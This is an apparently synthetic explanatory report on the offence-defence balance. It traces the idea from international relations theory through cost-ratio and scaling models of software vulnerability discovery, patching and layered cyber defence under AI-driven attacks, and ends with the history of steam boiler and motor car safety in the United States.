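# Can Defence Keep Pace with Dangerous Technology? The Offence-Defence Balance from Steam Boilers to AI

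## What the offence-defence balance is

The offence-defence balance describes how easy it is to carry out a given kind of attack compared with defending against it. Writers usually state it as a ratio of costs. Scholars of international relations developed the modern form of the idea in the late 1970s to explain why some periods have more wars than others. People who work on computer security, biotechnology and artificial intelligence have since adopted it, because new technologies in those fields give attackers and defenders new tools at the same time. They want to know whether defences can arrive in time when a technology makes harm easier, and how to tell. A ratio of costs only partly answers these questions, because it leaves out other important factors, such as how long people take to install a defence after its invention.

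### From the causes of war to a ratio of costs

The political scientist Robert Jervis set the terms of the modern debate in a 1978 article, "Cooperation under the Security Dilemma". A state faces a security dilemma when it cannot make itself safer without making its neighbours less safe. An army that guards a border, for example, can also cross it. Jervis argued that the dilemma is worst when attack is easier than defence, because each state then has more to fear from the others' forces and more reason to strike first. When defence has the advantage, a state can arm to protect itself without alarming its neighbours much.

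"Easier" is a loose word, and later authors tied it to money. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, quote the version that Sean Lynn-Jones, a scholar of international security, gave in 1995: the balance is the ratio of investments at which the attacker wins. If a state must spend $3 million on forces to mount a successful offensive against a state that has spent $1 million on its defence, the balance is 3:1. A higher first number is better for the defender. (Garfinkel and Dafoe turn the fraction upside down, so that a higher figure means an easier attack. Anyone comparing figures from two authors has to check which way up they are.)

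In 1998, Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann defined the balance in nearly the same way as Lynn-Jones, as the ratio of the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory to the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. Lynn-Jones's version implies that the ratio is fixed, so if $3 million just overcomes $1 million, $6 million must just overcome $2 million. Glaser and Kaufmann's ratio depends on what the defender has spent, so it can change as spending grows, and Garfinkel and Dafoe later modelled how it changes. Both definitions also treat success as all or nothing, which suits the capture of a province better than it suits a cyberattack, which may disrupt only part of a country's infrastructure.

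Van Evera (1998), in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, took a broader view, in which military doctrine, geography, social structure and alliances move the balance as well as technology. On this account, one could measure the balance by the chance that a determined aggressor would conquer a state with comparable resources, or by the advantage in resources that the aggressor needs for a given chance of success. The resource measure is close to Lynn-Jones's ratio with a probability attached. Van Evera also uses "offence-dominant" loosely, to mean only that attack is easier than usual, since conquering is almost never easier than defending. On the stricter usage, a contest is offence-dominant when a unit of spending buys more for the attacker, and defence-dominant when it buys more for the defender.

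The offence-defence balance is easily confused with first-strike advantage, which is what a side gains by moving first. Jervis counted this gain as part of the balance; Glaser and Kaufmann argued for keeping it separate, and Garfinkel and Dafoe agree. The two do interact, as an example from Van Evera shows. Suppose a surprise attack turns a state's two-to-one inferiority in forces into a two-to-one superiority. That gains the state little if attackers need three to one to conquer, but it may win the war if they need only one and a half to one.

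Jervis treated whether offensive weapons can be distinguished from defensive ones as a separate variable. Lynn-Jones (2001), in *Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?*, concedes that the two are often hard to tell apart. Military bridging equipment is a rare clear case, since it mainly helps an attacking army cross rivers in enemy territory. The cost ratio doesn't depend on this distinction, because even if two armies buy identical tanks, one can still ask how many more the attacker needs.

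### One balance or many

Jack Levy, another political scientist, had concluded by 1984 that the notion was too vague and too broad to be useful in theory. Critics later attacked Van Evera's definition on similar grounds. According to Lynn-Jones, they argued that it had too many ingredients to be measured and made the theory's main prediction circular. If "offence-dominant" covers everything that makes conquest easy, saying that such conditions bring war explains little. Other critics tested whether the balance could explain the outcomes of battles and the frequency of wars, and concluded that it could not. James Fearon argued that easy conquest should make war less likely, because a state that loses may lose everything, which ought to make its leaders careful. Van Evera thought the deduction sound but replied that very few policymakers in history had reasoned that way.

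Whether the balance predicts wars matters less to someone who only wants to measure it, because a cost ratio can be accurate either way. The criticism that the concept is vague is more serious. Lynn-Jones, who had defended the theory in 1995, partly accepted this criticism in 2001 and advised scholars to stop trying to define "the" balance. Different balances may exist for the whole world, for a region and for a pair of states.

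"You don't understand the offense-defense balance", a 2026 essay on the blog The Course Correct, criticises defensive acceleration, the programme of making the world safer mainly by speeding up defensive technologies. In its invented example, Countryland wants to seize half of mountainous Nationplace. The attack would cost Countryland three times what the defence costs Nationplace, so the balance is 3:1. If Countryland wants the whole territory instead, Nationplace has to spread a small population along every approach, and the ratio drops to 1:1. The ratio changes because the objective is different, even though the countries and their weapons are the same.

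If Nationplace attacks instead, the balance is 1:6. Countryland lies on an open plain and Nationplace has built its forces for offence, so Nationplace can attack for a sixth of what Countryland must spend to hold it off. There are therefore two balances, one for each direction of attack. Following Glaser and Kaufmann, the essay calls the product of the two the compound balance. Here it is 3/1 × 1/6 = 1/2, from which the essay infers that both countries have reason to prefer attack.

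That inference is too strong. A product below 1 guarantees that attacking is cheaper than defending for at least one of the two countries, but not necessarily for both. Suppose attacking costs Nationplace 1 and defending costs it 4. Given the two ratios, attacking would cost Countryland 12 and defending would cost it 6, so Countryland would do better not to attack. The essay's larger point still holds, and adding a third country makes it clearer. Suppose Countryland walls its borders, which improves its position against Nationplace. Its other neighbour, Stateground, has a secret stock of biological weapons and has held back only for fear that the disease would spread home. The walls remove that fear, so a measure that strengthens Countryland's defence against Nationplace also makes it easier for Stateground to attack.

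Garfinkel and Dafoe accept that it is often better to speak of "an" offence-defence balance, defined for a particular objective, form of conflict and set of actors. Such a balance can still be measured, at least in principle, once those terms and the level of spending are fixed. Lynn-Jones sketched a test that could be run at the US Army's training centre at Fort Irwin, California. A defending commander would receive a fixed sum, buy any conventional weapons at current prices and hold a position. An attacking commander would receive larger and larger sums until the attack succeeded a set share of the time, say 70 or 90 percent. The balance would be the ratio of the attacker's final sum to the defender's, and repeating the test every year under the same rules would show the trend.

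Lynn-Jones compared the result to a consumer price index. The basket of goods behind the index matches few people's shopping, and the index accounts poorly for changes in quality, but economists use it because it gives them some idea of the trend. The training exercise would be arbitrary in the same way. It would also be hard to run for past eras, and it could not show what leaders believed about the balance at the time, which Van Evera thinks affected the risk of war even more than the actual balance did.

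For new technologies, the practical lesson is to specify the attacker and the defender. Nobody can say whether AI in general favours attackers, but one might be able to say what it costs a criminal gang to break into a hospital's network and what it costs the hospital to keep the gang out.

### Adaptation before and after an attack

Even a well-specified ratio covers only the clash between attacker and defender. Some technologies do harm with no attacker involved, as when a boiler bursts, and a society can do much to limit harm before an attack begins and after one succeeds. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) offers a framework that covers these possibilities. It was written for AI, but little in its structure is specific to AI.

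They start from a chain of events. Someone develops a capability, which then diffuses, meaning that more users gain access to it. Someone uses it in a way that could do harm, whether on purpose or by accident. The use causes an initial harm, which leads to a wider impact. Their running example is spear phishing, the sending of fraudulent messages tailored to particular people. A criminal uses a general-purpose AI model to write such messages to a company's staff. The initial harm occurs if a message works and the criminal gets into sensitive files. The wider impact is the deaths that could follow if the company makes arms and the criminal sells the files to a foreign state, which copies a weapon or learns its weaknesses.

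At the first two links, development and diffusion, a society can change which capabilities exist or who has them. A developer could, for example, train a model to refuse harmful requests or release it in stages. Adaptation means reducing harm without changing either the capabilities or who has them. Bernardi and colleagues compare this to climate policy, where adjusting to the warming that happens anyway is a separate task from cutting emissions.

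They sort adaptation by the link at which it acts:

- **Avoidance** makes the harmful use harder or more costly. The company can make its employees' names and contact details difficult to find, and the state can threaten punishment. (Courts punish after the fact, but the deterrent works beforehand, so it belongs here.)
- **Defence** takes the phishing campaign as given and lowers its chance of success. The company can train its staff, flag suspicious messages, and let only a few people open the most sensitive files, and then only with colleagues' approval.
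- **Remedy** takes the break-in as given and limits what follows. The company might keep some false documents on its servers to mislead whoever buys the haul. Governments might give engineers with relevant unwritten know-how less reason to go and work for the buyer.

Avoidance and defence both affect a cost ratio because they make a successful attack more expensive, but remedy may not. For example, a hospital with backup power is no harder to attack than one without, but fewer patients suffer when the grid goes down. Remedy can therefore reduce harm even when attacks keep succeeding.

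The main argument for relying on adaptation is that AI capabilities spread. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing used to train OpenAI's language model GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic was advertising the same performance for a tenth of that. As costs fall, more people can build a given capability, and a government that wanted to control it would have to monitor ever smaller developers. Controls also block good uses along with bad ones. Restricting a model's knowledge of viruses, for example, may hinder students and medical researchers as well as terrorists. These problems make adaptation necessary, but they don't show that it would be enough. Bernardi and colleagues present their phishing measures and similar proposals as illustrations, and make no claim about how well each would work.

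Adaptation does not reliably happen by itself, either. Bernardi and colleagues describe it as a cycle in which people identify and assess a risk, identify and assess possible responses, carry out the best of them, measure the results, and then assess the remaining risk. They call a society resilient if it has a strong capacity to keep this cycle going. Much of the delay can come in carrying out the responses. Societies took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood. Countries may lack institutions able to act, or need one another's cooperation and fail to get it. Bernardi and colleagues worry that AI will create problems faster than institutions can respond, and that some of the damage will be irreversible.

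### Telling whether defence kept pace

Boiler explosions, missile attacks and computer worms have little in common, but three measures make it possible to compare how societies coped with them.

Harm per unit of use, such as deaths per mile driven or explosions per thousand boilers in service, is the broadest measure. Raw totals mislead because a successful technology spreads. If use triples while deaths double, the total rises even though deaths per use fall by a third. Harm per unit of use reflects the combined effect of avoidance, defence and remedy, and it works for accidents as well as attacks, but it does not show which of the three brought the improvement. It is also nearly useless for rare catastrophes, since we can learn little about the odds of a nuclear war next year from decades without one.

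Where there is a deliberate opponent, a more informative measure is the cost-exchange ratio, which is what the defender pays to cancel one more unit of attack divided by what that unit costs the attacker. If an extra missile costs $1 million and stopping it costs $3 million, the ratio is 3, which favours the attacker. (Lynn-Jones's 3:1 favoured the defender because it put the attacker's cost first.) The cost-exchange ratio concerns the next unit of attack, whereas Lynn-Jones compared whole forces, so the two can diverge as spending grows. An unfavourable ratio doesn't necessarily mean the defender will lose. A defender with ten times the attacker's budget can afford a ratio of 3, and may consider the expense worthwhile if it protects a city.

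The balance also depends on the delay between a threat and a deployed defence. This delay runs from when people can first do the harm in practice to when most of those at risk are protected, which may be long after an inventor has shown that protection is possible. A software patch, which removes a flaw from a program, protects users only once they have installed it, and a vaccine protects no one while it is in storage. Even a defence that is cheap and effective in principle can therefore arrive too late for some people. How much damage a delay allows depends on how quickly attackers learn the new method. A year's delay may allow little damage if they need two years to learn it, but a great deal if they need a week.

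## How the balance changes as both sides invest more

A fixed ratio such as Lynn-Jones's 3:1 implies that if two neighbouring countries both double their armies, invasion becomes no easier or harder. Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that this is often wrong, using the example of a country building a wall along its border. Half a wall does little good because the attacker can go round it, so the second half of the money buys far more safety than the first. In 1940, France's Maginot Line of fortifications stopped short of the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and the German plan took advantage of the gap. If both countries had spent twice as much, France might well have been harder to invade.

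Garfinkel and Dafoe describe such effects with a contest success function, F(A,D), which gives the degree of success the attacker can expect when the attacker invests A and the defender invests D. Success could mean square kilometres captured or computers disabled, and investment could mean dollars or divisions.

They derive two metrics from this function. Ratio-for-success is D divided by the smallest A that achieves a chosen level of success. Success-from-a-ratio is the success the attacker can expect at a chosen ratio of investments, such as equal spending. Both depend on D, so both can change as a conflict grows even if neither side outspends the other. They use the term offensive-then-defensive scaling for cases where a metric first rises with investment, which favours the attacker, and later falls.

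Their first model is a ground invasion. The attacker can strike at any of several points along a front, needs a local advantage in numbers to break through, and can fit only so many troops into one place. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its forces evenly, while the attacker concentrates. Suppose there are ten points, the attacker needs a two-to-one advantage, and one unit of force is the most that can usefully fight at one point. If each side has two units, the equivalent of 1.2 units gets through. If each side has five, nothing does, because the defender has half a unit at every point and the attacker can use only one unit at any of them. In the Normandy landings of 1944, the Allies used deception to make Germany spread its troops over many possible landing sites, but Allied troops were already crowding at least one of the beaches. With far larger armies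 on both sides, Germany could have held every plausible site more easily. With far smaller ones, the Allies might have landed too few troops to achieve anything inland.

### The same pattern in software

The second model concerns vulnerabilities, which are flaws in software that an attacker could use. A vulnerability is a zero-day if an attacker knows of it and the people who could fix it do not. Both sides search the same program, which contains N vulnerabilities, and one unit of effort finds one of them on average until none are left. The attacker therefore finds min(N,A), meaning A or N, whichever is smaller. The defender finds min(N,D). If the two searches are independent, the defender has missed any given vulnerability with probability (N − min(N,D))/N. Multiplying the attacker's finds by that probability gives the expected number of zero-days:

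min(N,A) × (N − min(N,D)) / N

Suppose there are N = 100 flaws to find and both sides make the same effort. With 10 units each, the attacker finds 10 flaws, the defender has probably found one of them, and 9 zero-days remain. The number of zero-days rises to 25 at 50 units each, then falls to 9 at 90 and zero at 100. A better search tool available to everyone works like extra effort. If it doubles both sides' finds from 10 to 20, the number of zero-days rises from 9 to 16, but if it doubles them from 50 to 100, the number falls from 25 to zero.

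An attacker who needs only one way in may not care whether there are 25 zero-days or 9. The effort needed to find the first one is more informative for that attacker. To expect one zero-day, the attacker needs about 1.1 units of effort when the defender puts in 10, 2 units when the defender puts in 50, and 10 units when the defender puts in 90. The ratio of the attacker's effort to the defender's goes from 1:9 to 1:25 and back to 1:9, so no single ratio describes the balance. By this measure, attack takes little effort until the defender has found almost every vulnerability.

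### When to expect the pattern

Garfinkel and Dafoe explain both results by the attack surface, meaning all the points where an attacker could strike. When spending is low, the two sides cover different points, and the attacker gains wherever the defender has little protection. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this "gap exploitation". As spending grows, the defender closes these gaps and comes close to covering every point, which they call "defensive saturation".

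Saturation helps the defender only if fully covering a point stops the attack there. This is true of software in the model, since a flaw that both sides know is no longer a zero-day. The attack as a whole must also fail if it fails at every point. Together, gap exploitation, saturation and these two conditions guarantee the pattern, although it could also arise in other ways.

Missile defence probably doesn't meet the saturation condition. If a warship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile and each interceptor works 80 percent of the time, 2 out of 10 missiles get through, and 20 out of 100, so growth on both sides helps the attacker. To saturate the attack surface, the ship would have to surround itself with a wall of interceptors, which would interfere with and destroy one another. Defensive drones might do better against a swarm of attacking drones because they can hover, coordinate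 and take on several attackers in turn. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible, but far from certain, that growing investment in drone swarms would eventually favour the defender.

The pattern applies when both sides add more of the same capability, but not necessarily when they develop new kinds of weapon. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance*, illustrate the difference with the dreadnought, a type of battleship. Its introduction was a qualitative change, while the later race between Britain and Germany to build more of them was a quantitative one. They think quantitative changes are easier to forecast because people discover the tactics for a new weapon partly by trial and error. They expect AI to bring both kinds of change. Their model has only one round, in which both sides spend everything at once, so it cannot show how long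 the offensive phase would last or how much damage attackers would do during it.

### Whether both sides find the same flaws

The software model assumes that the attacker and defender find flaws independently. If they tend to find the same flaws, the defender does better. For example, if each side finds 10 of 100 flaws, an average of one will match by chance, leaving the attacker with 9 zero-days. If half of them matched, the attacker would have only 5. Garfinkel and Dafoe report that such a correlation favours the defender but does not remove the overall pattern.

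The computer security researcher Eric Rescorla had earlier argued that matches are too rare for the search to be worthwhile. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, a 2004 workshop paper that a journal published the following year, considered someone who discovers a flaw and must decide whether to report it. Reporting leads to a patch, but it also tells every attacker about the flaw while many users have yet to install the patch. Silence costs nothing unless an attacker finds the flaw independently. In that case a few attackers use it privately for a time, and the public phase follows anyway. Reporting therefore reduces the expected cost of break-ins only if

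(chance of rediscovery) × (private cost + public cost) > public cost

If the public phase costs 100 and the private phase 20, the chance of rediscovery has to exceed 83 percent.

Rescorla then looked for evidence that years of searching had depleted the flaws left to find. In four operating system releases, the rate of discovery showed no clear decline. A larger set of 1,391 flaws showed a decline, but even with the data exaggerating it, the half-life of a flaw was about two and a half years. If the number of remaining flaws barely falls, any particular flaw is unlikely to be found twice. Rescorla suggested moving some of the effort into faster patching and recovery, though he did not claim to have proved that the search was useless. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's terms, he was describing low investment, where the defender has found only a small share of the flaws and extra effort on both sides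 helps the attacker.

The evidence since then is mixed. Ozment, in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (2005), examined the flaws for which Microsoft had credited a discoverer between 2002 and 2004. At least two people had independently found 14 of the 182 flaws (7.7 percent) before Microsoft released a patch. The true share may be higher, because Microsoft may not have credited everyone. Ozment also found signs that the supply of flaws in the OpenBSD operating system was shrinking, though his later work with more data showed a slower decline.

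Those discoverers all reported their finds to the vendor. It is more relevant how often attackers and defenders find the same flaws, and Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, came closer to measuring this. They obtained a private group's records of more than 200 zero-day exploits, which are working methods of attack, that it had built over 14 years. Outsiders found and disclosed 0.9 percent of the flaws in the group's stock in a typical 90 days, 5.8 percent in a typical year, and 40 percent over the whole 14 years. The average exploit lasted 6.9 years before anyone else made its flaw public, which led Ablon and Bogart to suggest that offence may have the advantage.

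The low overlap could mean that software has so many flaws that two searchers rarely find the same one. In that case more defensive effort will eventually help, as the model predicts. But Ablon and Bogart also suggest that private groups look for different flaws from public researchers and use different techniques. If that is the main reason for the low overlap, defenders who only do more of the same may keep missing the flaws that attackers hold.

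AI could change how much the flaws found by attackers and defenders overlap, because both may use the same or similar models. In *HoF-Bench*, Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) tested ten inexpensive models on 95 real flaws that an AI system from their security firm, AISLE, had discovered. With the relevant files, a short briefing and four attempts, all ten models found 21 of the flaws, and none found 11 others. If their successes had been independent, we would expect all ten to find fewer than one flaw in common, so their findings clearly overlap. But they also missed different flaws. One attempt by each of the four leading models found a combined 68 flaws on average, compared with 65 for four attempts by the best model. The test probably overstates the overlap in a real search, because it used flaws that an AI had already found and directed the models to the relevant files.

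Human maintainers seem to be a poor substitute for a defender's own AI. In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) had AI agents search 20 software projects, as they stood at the start of 2025, for bugs of every kind, not just security flaws. They compared the results with the 2,457 bugs that the projects' maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. The best agent found about a fifth of these, though most of its other reports also described real bugs. Within a given type of bug, repeated runs of one model matched each other about six times as often as they matched the maintainers' fixes. If the same holds for security flaws, defenders who rely on maintainers' usual fixes will leave in place most of the flaws that an attacker's AI would find, many of which they could have removed by searching with AI themselves.

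### New flaws and slow repairs

The model also assumes that nobody adds new flaws. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that a system that never changes has a finite number of vulnerabilities, but programmers keep changing most systems. A defender who finds 15 flaws a year in a program that gains 20 falls behind. Garfinkel and Dafoe accept this, and expect a decisive defensive advantage only if defenders can find most of the flaws in their systems and find them faster than new ones appear.

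*A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) treats open flaws as a queue, which grows as flaws arrive and shrinks as the defender deals with them or attackers exploit them. If AI makes all three processes four times as fast, flaws enter and leave the queue faster, but the number of open flaws stays the same in the long run. Equal progress therefore never brings a defensive phase in this model, because flaws also arrive faster. If AI speeds up arrivals and attacks but not defence, the queue grows substantially.

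Repair may be a more serious problem. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula, a flaw stops being useful to the attacker as soon as the defender discovers it. In practice someone has to write a patch and users have to install it. A simple extension, which is this report's own illustration and not part of their work, shows the effect. Let p be the share of the defender's finds that are fixed in the software people actually use. With equal effort x on both sides, and x no greater than N, the attacker is left with

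x × (1 − px/N)

usable flaws. This expression peaks at x = N/(2p). When p is 1, the peak comes at half of N, as before. When p is one half, it comes at N itself, where both sides have already found everything. At or below one half, the defensive phase never begins. For a program with 100 flaws, the attacker has this many left to use:

| Share of finds fixed in use (p) | Effort 10 each | Effort 50 each | Effort 90 each | Effort 100 each |
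|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 9 | 25 | 9 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 9.2 | 30 | 25.2 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 9.5 | 37.5 | 49.5 | 50 |
| 0.3 | 9.7 | 42.5 | 65.7 | 70 |

The repair rate hardly affects the result when effort is low, because the defender has found little to repair, but almost entirely determines it when effort is high.

The extension favours the defender in two ways. First, it assumes that attackers learn nothing from the defender's discoveries, whereas Rescorla's argument depends on attackers learning from them. If the defender publishes every flaw it finds, then with p at 0.8 and 50 units of effort each, the attacker has 35 usable flaws instead of 30. Second, the extension holds p constant, which assumes that repair capacity grows in step with discovery. If maintainers can fix only 20 flaws however many they hear about, p falls as the search improves, and the attacker ends up with 80 usable flaws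 when both sides have found all 100. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) models an organisation with this kind of limit, where a surge in reports also makes it harder to identify the urgent ones. It concludes that faster discovery is not enough as a defensive strategy.

Nobody has a good general estimate of p. Paina and colleagues calculate that, at maintainers' current pace, more than two-thirds of the valid bugs that AI agents report would stay unfixed for at least a decade. That would put p below one third, but the figure covers ordinary bugs as well as security flaws, and it is a projection of what maintainers would fix unprompted. They would presumably act faster on a credible report of a dangerous flaw.

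Delay does further harm if attackers gather around a flaw that stays open. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models this process, with each unpatched flaw attracting more attackers the more it already has. In this model, the expected number of exploits stays finite only if attacker activity grows more slowly than both the discovery of flaws and effective patching.

### Layers of defence when attacks multiply

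A defender who can't fix every flaw can still protect anything valuable with several layers of defence, such as passwords, firewalls, restricted permissions and systems that detect unusual activity. Lohn (2025), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, asks how well these layers would hold if AI greatly increased the number of attacks. Today's large-scale attacks, such as computer worms, mostly repeat one method, so a target that stops one copy usually stops them all. AI agents might vary each attempt, giving each one its own chance of success.

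In the simplest version, each of n layers fails against a given attempt with probability q, and the attacker has to defeat all of them. One attempt succeeds with probability qⁿ, and the chance that at least one of m attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − qⁿ)ᵐ

If each layer of defence fails 43 percent of the time, ten layers keep the risk that any of five attacks gets through at about one in a thousand. Keeping the risk that low against a million attacks takes 25 layers. The defender needs only two and a half times as many layers to withstand 200,000 times as many attacks, because each extra layer multiplies the difficulty of every attack, while each extra attack adds only one more chance of success.

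Lohn also considers layers that only slow the attacker down until the defender notices. The outcome depends on r, the ratio of the defender's detection speed to the attacker's speed in getting past a layer. An attempt gets through n layers undetected with probability e⁻ʳⁿ. When both sides speed up equally, r doesn't change, but faster attackers can make more attempts, so the defender needs a few more layers to compensate. The defender fares much worse if only the attacker speeds up. With 20 layers, halving r from 1 to 0.5 makes each attempt about 22,000 times as likely to succeed, and the defender would need 40 layers to restore the original probability.

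It is hard to say which way AI will move this ratio. Lohn notes that many attack steps are already automatic or have to wait for a person to open a message. Attackers often go slowly to avoid setting off alarms, and defenders can slow them further by requiring human approval for risky actions.

Attackers that learn from failure are more dangerous because they may be able to get past a layer again once they have beaten it, but the defender can catch them while they learn. In Lohn's example, 100,000 separate attackers face 15 layers, each of which takes 20 attempts to break on average, and the defender has a 5 percent chance of detecting each attempt. The chance that any attacker gets through is just under 5 percent. Doubling any one of the number of layers, the attempts each layer requires or the detection rate cuts that chance to roughly one in a hundred million.

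These results are encouraging for defenders, but they depend on the layers failing independently. If one stolen administrator's password opens five of the ten layers in the first example, those five count as one, and each attempt becomes about thirty times as likely to succeed. Lohn also points out that some systems, such as a website open to the public, have few layers, and that every added layer costs money or gets in the way of people's work. A large bank may be able to afford 25 good layers and the staff to watch them, but a small hospital may not, and attackers who can cheaply try every target will find the hospital.

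## Steam boilers and motor cars

Steam boilers and motor cars killed mainly by accident, so they should be among the easiest cases for defence. No opponent was looking for a way round each new safety measure, and casualties were regular enough to show which measures worked. Even so, the United States took 28 years to get from the first bill in Congress on steamboat explosions to a law that clearly reduced them.

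### Why boilers burst

The water in a high-pressure boiler is well above its normal boiling point and stays liquid only because of the pressure. If the shell tears, the pressure drops and some of the water turns to steam almost at once, taking up hundreds of times as much space. *Steam*, a boiler maker's handbook from the late nineteenth century, cites the engineer Robert Thurston's estimate that a plain cylindrical boiler at 100 pounds per square inch held enough energy to throw itself more than three and a half miles into the air.

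Shells usually tore because of some weakness, such as corrosion or overheating. On steamboats the best-known danger was low water. The pump that fed the boiler ran off the main drive shaft, so it stopped whenever the boat did, but the crew kept the fire going to save time. As the water level fell, the fire heated metal that water no longer covered. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, note that the great majority of explosions happened at or near docks. A separately powered pump, nicknamed the "doctor", solved the problem and came into wide use shortly before 1852.

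Steamboat engineers knew that low water was dangerous but not why. One popular theory was that water in the boiler broke down into hydrogen and oxygen and the hydrogen exploded. In 1830 an explosion on the *Helen McGregor* killed about 60 people near Memphis, and the Treasury paid the Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia, to investigate. Between 1831 and 1836 its researchers ran experiments that included blowing up boilers in a quarry. They disproved the hydrogen theory and showed that a boiler could burst without any sudden rise in pressure. But apart from the version in its journal, the Institute printed only 500 copies of the report, and few people on the rivers knew of the findings. In 1849 the government printed 10,000 copies of a new report with long extracts from the old one.

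### The steamboat laws of 1838 and 1852

Congress passed its first steamboat safety law in 1838, after the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati and killed 151 people. It required boiler inspections every six months but set no standard for them. Inspectors were paid only by the boats' owners, at $5 per inspection, so many inspections were perfunctory or fraudulent. The law also treated an explosion as evidence of negligence, but few victims sued, partly because many owners had too little money to be worth suing.

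The 1852 law put inspectors on the government's payroll. They had to test each boiler every year by filling it with water and raising the pressure to one and a half times its working pressure, which exposes a weak shell without causing a steam explosion. The law also capped working pressure at 110 pounds per square inch, required a locked safety valve that the crew could not tamper with, and had inspectors license engineers and pilots.

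Averaging the annual rates that Langlois and colleagues give for the western rivers produces these figures:

| Years | Explosions per 100 million person-miles | Deaths per 100 million person-miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1825–29 | 4.4 | 24 |
| 1833–37 | 2.3 | 22 |
| 1839–43 | 1.0 | 8 |
| 1848–52 | 0.8 | 11 |
| 1853–60 | 0.2 | 3 |

Both rates fell by more than half around the time the 1838 law passed, but explosions had been falling since the 1820s. After allowing for that trend, Langlois and colleagues found no significant effect from the law. With only 36 years of data, they could have missed a modest effect, but the law's inspections were weak, so there is little reason to expect one.

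They did find an effect for the 1852 law. Projecting the earlier trend forward, they estimate that without the law the explosion rate from 1853 to 1860 would have averaged 2.7 times the actual rate. The gap shrank from more than fourfold in 1853 to less than twofold in 1860, so the law may mostly have brought forward improvements that were coming anyway. Some of the credit probably belongs to the doctor pump and better water gauges, which spread at about the same time.

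Even after this improvement, the boilers of the badly overcrowded steamboat *Sultana* exploded on the Mississippi in 1865, killing more than 1,500 people.

### Insurance and codes on land

Federal inspection covered boilers on boats, but most boilers were on land. Scientific American's 1869 article *Boiler Explosions* complained that there were hundreds on land for every one on water, and that supervision of the land boilers was so poor "as almost to amount to nothing".

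Private insurers had begun to fill the gap. In Manchester, England, steam users formed an association in 1855 to inspect boilers, and a company founded in 1859 added insurance. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company brought the combination to the United States in 1866. According to the company, now called HSB, its founders reasoned that insurance would give owners a reason to accept inspections and would guarantee the quality of those inspections. An insurer that pays for explosions loses money if its inspectors are careless, whereas the inspectors of 1838 received their $5 regardless of how carefully they worked.

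Fitch, in *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, describes how this worked 50 years later. Insurers spent about half of their premium income on inspection, and attempts to save on it tended to cost more in claims. In the ten years to 1915, inspectors found about 1.69 million defects and classed 184,240 of them as dangerous. In 1915 alone they found 1,489 overloaded safety valves and 40 boilers with no pressure gauge. Inspectors surely prevented some explosions, but Fitch, who was writing for fellow insurers, doesn't compare insured boilers with uninsured ones, so the paper doesn't show how many.

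Inspection was voluntary for most factory owners, and explosions continued. Hartford counted 170 in 1880, with 259 people killed and 555 injured, as Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere* reported the following March. *The True Harnessing of Steam*, a history by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, reports that about 100,000 boilers were in service by 1890 and that more than 2,000 had exploded in the previous decade. That is roughly two explosions a year for every thousand boilers. The hazard was also growing, because factories wanted more power. Typical working pressure rose from 30 pounds per square inch in 1850 to 80 in 1890.

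On 20 March 1905 an old boiler, in use because the newer one needed maintenance, exploded at the Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts. The four-storey building collapsed and caught fire, trapping workers under timber and machinery. Fifty-eight people died and 117 were hurt. Within about two years, Massachusetts adopted a short set of boiler rules, including pressure limits and standards for parts such as rivets. Explosions still occurred in the state, including one at an ice company near Pittsfield that killed 17 people in December 1910, according to US Deadly Events' *Boiler explosion, Morewood Lake Ice Company*.

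A manufacturer selling across the country now might have to meet a different code in each state. ASME began work on a common code in 1911 and published it in 1915, over the objections of some boiler makers and railway managers. One Philadelphia manufacturer accused the society of trying to sabotage his company. By the early 2000s, 49 states had written parts of the code into law.

Boilers and other pressure vessels killed 12 people in the United States in 2001, down from 14 the year before, according to official inspectors' figures reported in ACHR News' *Boiler Injuries Increased in 2001* (2002). In 1880, when the population was less than a fifth as large, boilers alone killed more than 20 times the 2001 number. The codes explain only part of the decline, because electric motors also replaced many factory steam engines, so fewer people worked beside high-pressure boilers.

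### Deaths on the road

The National Safety Council (NSC), an American non-profit organisation, has figures for car deaths going back to the 1920s. The figures below for years up to 1987 come from Langlois and colleagues, and the last comes from the NSC's *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026* (2026).

| Period | US deaths per 100 million vehicle miles |
|---|---|
| 1923–27 (average) | 18.2 |
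| 1943–47 (average) | 10.5 |
| 1957 | 6.0 |
| 1967 | 5.5 |
| 1977 | 3.4 |
| 1987 | 2.6 |
| January–June 2026 | 1.12 |

The latest official figure is lower. In *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* (2026), the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, estimates 16,750 deaths in the first half of 2026, or 1.02 per 100 million miles. It counts only deaths within 30 days of a crash on a public road, while the NSC uses a wider definition.

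Total deaths rose to about 55,000 in 1972 because Americans were driving so much more, even though the death rate had fallen to less than a third of its level in the 1920s. The same thing has happened on a smaller scale since 2015. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) shows deaths rising from 35,484 in 2015 to 36,640 in 2025, while the rate fell from 1.15 to 1.10.

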